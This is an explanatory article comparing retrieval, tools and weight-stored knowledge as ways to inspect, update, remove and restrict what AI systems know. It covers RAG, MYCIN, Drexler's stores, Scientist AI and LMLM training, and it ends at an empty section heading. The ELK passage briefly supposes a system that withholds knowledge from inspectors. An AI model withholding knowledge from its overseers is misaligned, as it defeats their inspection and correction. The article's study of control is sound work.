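# Retrieval and external tools versus knowledge in model weights: which gives more control over an AI system

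## Knowledge in weights and knowledge outside them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone. A model can also answer from an external store, which is any collection outside the weights that it reads during use, such as a document corpus, a database or a search index.

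The people who run a system can edit a line in a document more easily than they can change knowledge held in the weights. This is the reason for externalising, which means moving knowledge or a capability out of the weights and into a store or a tool, in the hope of controlling the system better. The idea is older than language models, since expert systems already kept their facts apart from the program that reasoned over them. Whether it works depends on how the parts connect.

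In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs an assistant built on a language model. On Monday, the guideline for a drug cuts the maximum daily dose from 40 mg to 20 mg. On Tuesday, a doctor asks the assistant for the maximum dose.

### The answer from the weights

Developers train a model by having it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. To complete the sentence "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model needs some English and one fact about Merkel, and it learns both through the same adjustments to the same weights. Ordinary training therefore doesn't store knowledge in a separate place. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as indistinguishable from skill in language and reasoning, both in how a model acquires it and in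 how the weights represent it.

Researchers have a rough idea of where a model stores facts. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which adds information to the model's internal representation of each word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these blocks as recalling information. For example, once the features for "Michael" and "Jordan" have combined, the block adds what training has linked to that person. But a model has to represent far more features than it has weights, according to *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025), so each weight takes part in many pieces of knowledge.

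In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how many layers a model needs to recall a single fact. They used 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B completed correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B did. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In a sentence about Merkel, they replaced the model's representation of her name with that of Bill Gates in as many layers as they could while the model still answered "German". The layers they could not overwrite were the ones needed to recall the fact, and these averaged about six in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input layer. In 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen, they also found a second set of layers, deeper in the network, that could produce the same fact. It is unclear whether a model ever uses this second route in normal operation,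 but someone who edits a fact at one point in the network cannot assume that there is no other route to it.

Some knowledge in a model's weights can be suppressed through a single neuron. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one person or place across many different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B they found one for Barack Obama. When they reversed and tripled its activation, the model kept only about 12% of its measured recall of facts about Obama, but more than 99% of its recall about Donald Trump. The intervention had this selective effect for 131 of 200 popular entities, though the evidence from the other six models was weaker. Even when it works, the intervention affects everything the model recalls about Obama at once, so it can't be used to correct a single fact such as his birthplace.

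Researchers disagree about how legible neurons are in general. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why it is hard to read weights like a computer program: large weights can connect parts of a network that never operate together, and so suggest a function that does not exist. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. One neuron in a Llama model helps supply the word "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the writer of the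 fourth Gospel. Weights may well turn out to be more readable than most of the field believed, but still be hard to correct one fact at a time.

For the doctor's question, a model relying on its weights can give only the old figure or a guess, since training ended before Monday. Retraining would not reliably fix this. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) asked eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 a set of 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, without giving them any text to consult. Between 32% and 41% of the answers gave the outdated verdict, although most of the newer verdicts predated the end of training. Some of these answers are probably plain errors, since the models had only three verdicts to choose from. But one model's training data is public, and older reviews appear in it more often than recent ones, so a new finding is heavily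 outnumbered at first.

Weights also don't keep editions of a guideline clearly separate. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that when models were asked about a superseded guideline by its year, they reached only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current one. A blend of editions in the weights, rather than a dated series an operator could choose from, would explain both this result and the finding that old verdicts persist, although the two seem to conflict.

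### The answer from a store

The other routes use the context, the text a model receives for one request. It contains the doctor's question, the hospital's standing instructions and anything else the software adds. The weights stay fixed while the model processes this text, so a document in the context can affect an answer without training.

In retrieval augmentation, software searches an external store for passages that match a request and places them in the model's context before it answers. The usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which combined what it called parametric memory (a model's weights) with non-parametric memory (an index of Wikipedia).

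Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A separate, smaller network called the encoder then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training shapes the vectors so that a question and a passage that answers it get a high similarity score. The software stores the vectors in an index, each with a link back to its passage.

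When the doctor's question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The software scores each passage by the inner product, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. With vectors of only two numbers, the question might be (0.8, 0.1), the new dosing passage (0.9, 0.2) and a passage on visitor parking (0.1, 0.9). The dosing passage scores 0.74 and the parking passage 0.17. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the index uses shortcuts to find the passages likely to score highest without scoring every one. The software joins the text of the best few passages to the question and gives the combined text to the model, which generates an answer.

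Lewis and colleagues wrote the last two steps as one formula. In the version that uses one passage for a whole answer, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ runs over the top-scoring passages. The first factor comes from the similarity scores. The second is the model's own probability for the answer once passage $z$ is in its context. Many later systems drop the sum and put several passages into one context, but the second factor remains, and it depends on the weights as well as on the passage.

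In one example, a model drew on both retrieved passages and its weights within a single sentence. It was writing a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, and the retrieved passages named two of his novels. The passages mattered for the first word of each title, and after that their influence evened out. A model without retrieval, given "The Sun", completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* from its weights.

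On Tuesday, the hospital's assistant can answer 20 mg if the pharmacy has added Monday's guideline to the store and refreshed the index. But splitting the guideline into passages may separate the dose from the group of patients it applies to, or an outdated ward handbook may still contain the 40 mg figure and rank higher in the search. In 71% of cases on a fact-checking test, the top passage retrieved by Lewis and colleagues' system came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence. In 90% of cases, at least one of the top ten passages did.

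### The answer from a tool

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, that the model can request. In the hospital, it might be a lookup in the pharmacy's live database. The context lists the available tools and the format for requesting them. The model writes a call in that format, in this case with the names of the lookup function and the drug. A program outside the model detects the call, pauses the generation, runs the function and adds the result, "20 mg", to the context. The model then continues and may write another call, for example to a calculator that adjusts the dose for a patient's kidney function.

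The model only produces text, and an outside program accesses the database. That program can therefore log the call, check who is asking, or refuse it.

In the retrieval pipeline above, software searches on every request. In the tool loop, it searches only if the model writes a call, so the model may answer 40 mg without a search. Feldman and colleagues measured this failure in a system whose model emits a special marker to request a fact. Software then takes the model's internal state at that point as the query, instead of the text an ordinary tool call would use. It inserts the closest entry from a store into the context and lets generation resume. When the researchers forced a lookup before each answer, scores rose by up to 9.3 points, so the model had been skipping lookups that would have helped.

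### Four operations and two conditions

"Control" here means the ability to do four things with a system's knowledge, which are to inspect, update, remove and restrict it. Inspecting means finding out what the system knows about a subject and what it used for a given answer. Updating means replacing one piece of knowledge with another, so that later answers follow the new one. Removing means making the system behave as if it had never had the piece. Restricting means keeping the piece but making it available only to certain people or for certain purposes.

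Inspecting, updating, removing and restricting knowledge are routine clerical tasks when the knowledge is in an external store. Lewis and colleagues called their index "human-readable" and "human-writable", and the hospital's pharmacist needs little more than that to read, correct or delete the dosing page. A permission check before the search can keep trial protocols from everyone outside the trial. The same operations are research problems when the knowledge is in weights. Inspection requires experiments like the ones on Merkel and Obama, and updating requires further training or edits to selected weights. Removal is called unlearning. Restriction usually means training the model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in the weights.

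But the pharmacist wants to control what the assistant tells doctors, and controlling the store achieves that only if two conditions hold.

For the store to give control, the answer must change when the operator changes the relevant entry and nothing else. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They kept the weights fixed and switched between Wikipedia indexes from the two dates. With the index that matched the year in question, the system named the right leader 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong index, it did so 12% and 4% of the time. The answers depended strongly on the store, but the questions were short and each answer was a single name. This dependence does not hold everywhere. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng,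 Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models updated guideline text, and even the strongest recognised the revision 20.1 percentage points more often than it fully used it.

The other condition is that no other route supplies the same information. In the hospital, the 40 mg figure could come back through the weights, the forgotten handbook or a web search tool. Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. Some of those passages may have held useful clues, so the answers may not have come from the weights alone, but a purely extractive system, which can only copy from passages, would have scored zero in those cases.

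Some of these operations depend on the conditions more than others. An update can succeed even if the old figure remains in the weights, provided that the search finds the new page every time and the model follows it. Removal and restriction can't work this way, because they leave no new text to outweigh the old. For example, *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the EAU guideline dropped its recommendations on the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer in 2025, after the drug's US approval for that use was withdrawn. A store that holds only the new edition has no recommendation on this use to retrieve, and a model trained on the 2024 edition can still give the old one from its weights.

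Switching retrieval off directly tests whether a model can still answer from its weights. Feldman and colleagues trained their model to copy facts from an external store and excluded those facts from what it learned to predict. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the version with 360 million weights scored 46.5 with the store and 13.5 without it, slightly below the 16.2 of an ordinary model trained on the same text. But on a test of completing factual sentences, it scored 47.4 with the store and 27.4 without it, so even this model's weights still supplied a good deal.

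Operators can also give stored information a second route into the model's predictions. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents a way to reduce the storage and computing time that retrieval requires. The method trains previously retrieved information into an added parametric memory, which then adjusts the model's predictions without any search. The original weights don't change, so an operator could presumably detach the whole memory. But deleting one page from the store would not remove what the memory had already absorbed from it. If a hospital had used the method before Monday, it could correct the guideline in its store and still have 40 mg in the trained memory.

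## Separating knowledge from inference, from expert systems to retrieval

An expert system gives specialist advice by applying stored facts and rules to a case. The expert systems of the 1970s had no trained weights in which a deleted fact could survive. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University started in 1972 to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. Its knowledge base held the medical facts and rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the ease of keeping the two separate as one reason for writing MYCIN in the programming language LISP. LISP also let the programmers edit rules as data.

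### MYCIN's rules and its engine

Under Rule 009, a typical example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and its shape is coccus, or round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conclusion would hold if both conditions were definitely true. The rule contains no instruction about when to use it. The engine determined that by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back through the rules to the data that would establish it.

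*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes part of a MYCIN consultation. The goal was to identify an organism from a blood culture, so the engine went through the rules that draw conclusions about identity. Rule 009 required the gram stain, which no rule could infer, so MYCIN asked the doctor, who answered that it was negative. Rule 009 still failed because the organism was a rod. Rule 003 required the organism's category, so finding the category became a new goal. Rule 037 could supply it for a gram-negative, rod-shaped, facultative organism (one that grows with or without oxygen), provided that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. No rule could infer that last condition either, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

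When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displayed its current goal, which was to determine the organism's category. It listed the three conditions of Rule 037 already established, the one still missing, and the conclusion if that one also held, that the organism probably belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moved up a level, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. The command HOW moved down instead, to the support for a conclusion already reached. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited Rule 027, which supported that conclusion at 0.8 and the alternative, anaerobic, at 0.2. For the gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

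A doctor could check the arithmetic too. MYCIN multiplied the certainty of a rule's weakest condition by the rule's own factor. If the infection was definitely not hospital-acquired, the weakest condition in Rule 037 was facultative, with a certainty of 0.8, so the category's certainty was 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

These explanations were a record of what the program had done. MYCIN kept a tree of its goals, listing the rules it had tried under each goal and why any had failed. The WHY and HOW commands printed parts of that tree. Translating the rules into English took little extra work because the programmers had built them all from a library of 60 basic functions. MYCIN also came close to meeting the two conditions for control over a store. Changing a rule changed the conclusions that depended on it. The inference engine contained no medical knowledge, so the knowledge in a deleted rule could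 be recovered only from other rules, which anyone could read.

William van Melle showed that MYCIN's engine was separate from its medical rules by removing those rules and turning the rest into a tool called EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". Other teams added their own rules to build PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, and SACON, which advised engineers on how to use a structural analysis program.

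Randall Davis, another member of the Stanford group, wrote TEIRESIAS so that experts could correct the rule base without a programmer. If a specialist disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led them back through the rules that had produced it to find the faulty or missing rule. The specialist typed a new rule in simple English, and TEIRESIAS translated it into LISP, then back into English for the specialist to approve. It also compared the new rule with existing ones on the same subject. For example, if those rules usually mentioned both the site of a culture and the organism's point of entry into the body, and the new rule left out the site, TEIRESIAS suggested adding it. It then ran the case again.

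### Strategy hidden in the rules

William Clancey found the limits of this arrangement when he built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's rules. Students wanted to know why a rule was right and why a doctor would think of it at that moment, but the rule base often didn't contain the explanation. His 1983 paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, argued that the rules depended on structural, strategic and supporting knowledge that nobody had written down.

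One of his examples was a rule for meningitis that applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition comes before the alcoholism condition because the engine tested conditions in order, so if the patient was a child, the rule failed before MYCIN could ask about alcoholism. The earlier conditions also followed a diagnostic strategy, establishing meningitis and then a bacterial cause before the rule suggested particular bacteria. Swapping two conditions would not have changed the rule's logic, but it would have changed how MYCIN behaved. WHY could print the conditions in order but could not explain the order, because the rule didn't include the reason for it. The explanation program did not read the engine's code either. According to Scott and colleagues, the programmers had built the information it needed about the engine into separate routines, one for each type of question.

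The medical reasons for the rules were also missing. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled puzzling in 1975 over a simple rule about tetracycline and children under seven. The rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and stains developing teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe described a rule for combining carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside that left out the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Missing reasons make a rule base harder to control, because a maintainer who doesn't know why a rule exists can't tell when it is no longer correct.

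Clancey's remedy was to write down the hidden knowledge, and in a later system, NEOMYCIN, he expressed the diagnostic strategy as separate rules. In the 1970s the group had thought of the written reasons for a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. By 1993 Clancey called them design rationales composed after the fact, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

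At Digital Equipment Corporation, strategy hidden in the rules made an expert system hard to maintain. XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University first wrote under the name R1, checked customers' orders for computers and worked out how to fit the components together. It had several hundred rules around 1980 and more than 6,000 by 1987, and about half of them changed every year as the company's products changed. Editing one rule was easy, but it was hard to work out which other rules would then run earlier, later or not at all. Engineers eventually rebuilt the system with a method called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", which was more or less what Clancey had recommended.

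Writing the rules was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, described knowledge acquisition as the critical bottleneck in AI. MYCIN's rules came from repeated meetings with two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, who stated rules and then saw their effects in a working prototype. Experts often can't say how they reach a judgement, and exceptions to a rule tend to be noticed only when the program gets a case wrong. TEIRESIAS made corrections easier to enter, but an expert still had to notice the error and know what the rule should have been.

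### Language models with a store attached

Training on text largely removed this bottleneck, since a model can learn from what people have already written. It also put the knowledge into the weights. From 2019 onwards, several groups moved some of that knowledge back out of the weights.

kNN-LM, developed by researchers at Stanford and Facebook, leaves a trained language model as it is and adds a large table. For each position in a collection of text, the table holds the model's internal vector for the words so far, paired with the word that came next. To predict a word $w$ after some text $c$, the system finds the stored vectors closest to the current one (its "k nearest neighbours"), turns their next words into probabilities, and mixes these with the model's own:

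$$p(w \mid c) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid c) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid c).$$

In the hospital example, suppose that the table contains the new guideline and gives "20" a probability of 0.9 and "40" a probability of 0.1, while the weights give them 0.2 and 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value the researchers used on a standard Wikipedia test, "20" gets 0.375 and "40" gets 0.55, so the old dose remains more likely even though the table is correct. A large enough $\lambda$ would reverse the result. With this formula, an operator can at least set the balance between the table and the weights directly. Most later systems have no such setting, because they feed retrieved text into the model and let the network determine how much that text affects the output.

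In REALM (2020), published months before RAG, Google researchers trained the search component together with the language model. The model learned to fill in words hidden from a passage with the help of documents retrieved from Wikipedia, and training favoured retrieving documents that made the right word more likely. REALM answered 40.4% of Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine, correctly. A version of Google's T5 model with about 30 times as many weights but no documents to search answered 34.5% correctly.

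DeepMind's RETRO (2021) had a far larger store of 2 trillion tokens. It divides text into chunks of 64 tokens, finds similar chunks in the store, and feeds them into the model's intermediate layers. With 7.5 billion weights, RETRO predicted a broad collection of text about as well as GPT-3, which has about 25 times as many. Evidently a store can substitute for many weights. But with retrieval switched off, RETRO still predicted text about as well as an ordinary model of its size, so its weights still held a lot of knowledge.

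The main difference from MYCIN is that a language model, which serves as the inference engine, also learns facts from the training that teaches it to read and reason. Removing MYCIN's knowledge base left EMYCIN, which could not name any bacteria, while removing RETRO's store leaves an ordinary language model. Later researchers have tried to remove facts from the model, by training models to look them up or by aiming for a small "cognitive core" that reasons well and remembers little.

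Retrieval eases some of the problems of expert systems. A hospital doesn't have to translate its guidelines into rules, and a guideline can include the reason for its advice, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. Nobody has to work out the order in which 6,000 rules will run. However, the operator loses the record of reasoning that MYCIN kept. A retrieval system can list the passages it supplied to the model, but the list doesn't show how the model used them to reach its answer.

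### Drexler's external stores

Some researchers have proposed separating knowledge from inference to make advanced AI safer. In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) suggested that machines keep their knowledge in what he called quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. These are graphs that use vectors in place of words and links between them in place of grammar. He hoped that systems built on QNRs would complement or replace today's "opaque, error-prone" models.

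In later writing he connected the idea to corrigibility, which means that an AI system doesn't interfere when people correct it. If each concept or rule has its own readable representation in an external store, changing one might be something like editing a set of statements. If many AI systems draw on the same store, people can revise what the systems rely on without changing the rewards or experiences that shaped each one.

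He also pointed out that a system can rely on a store without constantly consulting it. Developers can distil the store's contents into a neural model, training it to reproduce them so that it can handle common operations alone. Later corrections to the store then don't reach the model, as with the trained memory in *From Lookups to Lessons*. The argument from corrigibility therefore holds only for knowledge that the system looks up each time it is needed.

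One critic doubted that the knowledge would stay in the readable part. If a system made to store what it learns in simple graphs performs as well as an unconstrained one, the critic argued, the complicated knowledge has most likely moved into whichever parts the designers left unconstrained. Drexler replied that designers decide how much capacity each part gets, and that an agent with access to a large shared store needs only enough for its own task. RETRO gives this reply some support, since a store allowed it to be much smaller than GPT-3. But RETRO still has 7.5 billion weights, which leave plenty of room for knowledge that nobody can read.

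His essay *Large Knowledge Models*, updated in July 2025, extends the idea to a store covering all public information. Each entry would be a separate object made of vectors and labelled with its sources, so that people could add, remove or update it without retraining anything. AI systems would also reason over the entries, add their conclusions and record how they reached them. The essay reports no experiments. Its entries would be harder to read than MYCIN's rules, which had exact English translations. A person would need another model to put a vector entry into words, and the translation might lose something. Removing a source would also be difficult, because it would mean finding every conclusion drawn from it, which is possible only where the system had recorded the derivation.

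### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal sounds more like an expert system, because it separates a world model from an inference machine. The main purpose, however, is to build an AI that predicts and explains without having goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observe that ordinary language models don't separate knowledge into well-specified causes and effects. In their design, the world model generates theories about what causes what. It gives each theory $T$ a weight $p(T \mid D)$, which is higher the better the theory predicts the observed data $D$ and the shorter its description. The inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ by averaging over the theories:

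$$p(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T p(T \mid D)\, p(Y \mid X, T).$$

This has the same form as the formula for RAG, with theories in place of retrieved passages. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one gives a proposed action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it 2%. The average is 46%, which is enough to stop the action. A system that relied only on the second theory would have allowed it.

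The world model resembles a knowledge base in that its theories are written in ordinary or formal language, which a person could read. It is also meant to be compact. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the rules of Go, which fit on a page of code, while playing well takes a large neural network. MYCIN, by contrast, had a small inference engine and a large body of rules.

But one neural network generates the theories, rather than an expert, and there is no finished list from which an operator could delete an entry. The inference machine is also a neural network, since averaging over every possible theory would take too much computation, and it learns largely from synthetic examples that the world model produces. It therefore absorbs the theories into its own weights, much as a distilled model absorbs a store, and correcting the world model would presumably not change the answers until the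 inference machine was retrained. The 2025 paper accepts that the machine's direct answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", although users could ask for explanations in increasing detail. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the proposal never explicitly defines how much of the world the theories would cover, so the world model may or may not include people's social and mental lives.

The resemblance is weaker still in the 2026 versions from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes an estimator that gives probabilities and a generator that proposes hypotheses. The world model is "only implicit within the estimator" until the generator draws parts of it out as causal claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) calls the two parts the Predictor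 and the Explainer. The Predictor can answer directly from its network or average over statements the Explainer suggests. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 to imagine "a neural net with some extra apparatus around it". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* calls the Predictor a "queryable" network of theories. It argues that the Predictor can't predict efficiently by memorising facts and must learn how the world works, which is a reason to put knowledge into weights.

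In these designs, people can still read and edit the training data and the code around the Predictor. Before training, contextualization labels each piece of text as either a fact or a communication. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a certain source made the claim at a certain time, and only things like measurements, proofs and the output of executed code count as observed facts. However many such pages it trains on, the Predictor should learn more about the people who write them, not that the Earth is flat. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this process but no finished algorithm. Sorting the world's text by what counts as an established fact could become a new knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

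The surrounding code decides what to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55%. The code then has the Predictor estimate the chance of harm if it releases this figure and the chance of the same harm if it releases nothing. The estimate for releasing it is 30%, far too high for a toxin, so the user gets no prediction. Of the four operations, the code performs restriction but not removal, because everything the Predictor has learned about the toxin stays in its weights. Control therefore depends on nobody being able to query the Predictor except through that code.

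Critics have mostly attacked the claim that such a system would have no goals. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. In the critic's example, a program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player once someone uses its ratings to choose moves. The critic also expected the proposed safeguards to fail at superhuman ability. A defender replied that the training signal makes the difference, because rewarding a system for the effects of its outputs over months or years is likely to produce an agent, while rewarding accurate answers is much less likely to. The critic agreed that the proposals push in the right direction. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, other critics think Scientist AI may come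 too late to matter because frontier models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

The objection most relevant to control over knowledge concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned. A theory written in plain language is little help if the network's predictions rest on something else. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, replies that a separate syntax for facts lets people ask what the system holds to be true, instead of what a person would say. He accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem and that the system may withhold knowledge, but argues that it will not lie. Even if he is right, an inspector who asked the system about a subject and learned nothing could not conclude that it lacked the knowledge.

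## Training models to look facts up instead of memorising them

Retrieval augmentation gives a model an external store of information but doesn't remove any facts from its weights. Since 2025, several groups have tried to keep facts out of the weights by changing what a model has to predict during training.

### Leaving facts out of the loss

The LMLM ("large memory language model" in one version of the paper and "limited memory language model" in another) is an early design of this kind. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte". A model needs to learn that people have birthdays, birthplaces and mothers, because this helps it with many other sentences. The particular date, town and name help with very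 little else, so the model should look those up.

The researchers first had to mark such facts throughout the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o annotated a small sample. In the Napoleon sentence, an annotator inserts a lookup after "born on", with an entity ("Napoleon"), a relation ("Birth Date") and a value ("August 15, 1769"). GPT-4o was given the whole passage, so some of its lookups relied on information from later in the text, which a model writing from left to right would not have. To filter out such lookups, the researchers briefly trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the sample and discarded the lookups it predicted least accurately. They trained another copy of the model on the remaining lookups and used it to annotate the full corpus. The resulting 54.6 million triples of entity, relation and value, covering 9.5 million entities, became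 the store.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is a penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. The LMLM's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability given by a model with weights $\theta$. An ordinary loss adds up every position. Here the set $\mathcal{I}$ leaves out the retrieved values and the marker that closes each lookup.

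In the annotated text, Napoleon's birth date appears twice, first as the lookup result and then in the rest of the sentence. The lookup result doesn't count towards the loss, so training never pushes the weights to produce it from memory. By the time the model has to predict the date for the loss, it is already in the context and the model only has to copy it. The model therefore learns to request the date at the right moment and repeat what comes back.

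When the finished model writes about Napoleon, it generates the entity and relation to look up. Software converts them into a vector, finds the most similar triple in the store and inserts its value into the text, and the model then continues writing. The match doesn't have to be exact, so a request for "Date of Birth" can find "Birth Date".

### Queries without words

Triples suit simple facts such as birthdays better than explanations such as why young children should avoid tetracycline. Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues released in July 2026, instead stores short passages of ordinary text, each linked to its source document. The "Co" stands for "continuous-query", because the query is the model's internal state at the marker that requests a fact, rather than a written entity and relation.

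Co-LMLM's training combines two losses. One is a masked next-token loss like the LMLM's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta).$$

The set $M$ contains the positions after each opening marker, up to and including the closing marker. The opening marker stays in the loss because the model must learn when to look up a fact.

The other is a contrastive loss, which trains the vectors used for searching. For each marked fact, a small model writes a question that the fact answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" Let $f^{(i)}$ be the vector that Co-LMLM produces at the marker for fact $i$, and $q^{(i)}$ the vector it produces at the end of the matching question. The score $s_{ik}$ is the inner product of $f^{(i)}$ and $q^{(k)}$, and measures how well question $k$ matches fact $i$. For a batch of $B$ such pairs, the loss uses

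$$\ell^{(i)}_{f \to q} = \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

Here $k$ runs over all the questions in the batch. The fraction is the probability of picking the right question for the fact. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.07, controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. For example, suppose the batch has only two questions, and the Napoleon marker scores 0.8 with its own question and 0.6 with one about Wellington. The fraction is then 0.95, and training pushes it towards 1. A mirror-image term, $\ell^{(i)}_{q \to f}$, picks the right fact for each question. The full loss is

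$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{1}{2B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \left( \ell^{(i)}_{f \to q} + \ell^{(i)}_{q \to f} \right),$$

where $\lambda$, the weight on the contrastive part, is 0.25.

The questions are needed only for training. If two passages give Napoleon's birthday in different words, training pulls both vectors towards the same question, and so towards each other. After training, the researchers ran the model over the corpus again and saved the vector at each marker as the address of the fact that followed. Wikipedia yielded about 240 million entries. Adding FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, brought the total to 2.2 billion.

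An auditor can read the facts Co-LMLM retrieves but not its queries. Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that wrote each query as a question in English. An auditor could read those queries, but this version scored 43.2 on PopQA, the test of questions about lesser-known people and things, against 50.6 for Co-LMLM, and took about 13 times as long to form a query.

### Comparisons with larger models

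Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 382 million weights. Their tests included FactScore, which measures the share of claims in a generated biography that a reference source supports. Their largest model scored 31.9 with its store, while an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights and no store, scored 34.0.

Co-LMLM comes in two sizes, with 135 million and 360 million weights. The larger version scored 34.2 on FactScore, compared with 10.0 for its ordinary counterpart and 22.9 for an LMLM that Feldman and colleagues rebuilt at the same size. These figures aren't directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues', because the two groups used different prompts and different models to grade the biographies.

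A 360-million-weight Co-LMLM trained on Wikipedia and web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 deliberately difficult factual questions. This was about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores for those two models came from a public leaderboard, and the paper doesn't state whether the models had search. They probably didn't, since the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge stored in the weights. If so, the result compares a small model that can look things up with larger ones that can't.

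A fairer comparison gives the ordinary model a store too. When Feldman and colleagues put four Wikipedia passages in its context, its score rose from 1.3 to 15.3 on SimpleQA Verified and from 18.9 to 33.9 on PopQA. Co-LMLM still scored higher on both, with 21.7 and 50.6. But it scored lower on TriviaQA, with 36.9 against 42.5, and much lower on T-REx, a test of completing factual sentences, with 54.5 against 86.4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RAG does well on T-REx because many of the completions appear verbatim in Wikipedia. Still, ordinary retrieval provides much of the gain in accuracy, so the stronger reason to train a model this way would be that it keeps facts out of the weights.

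### Switching off the store

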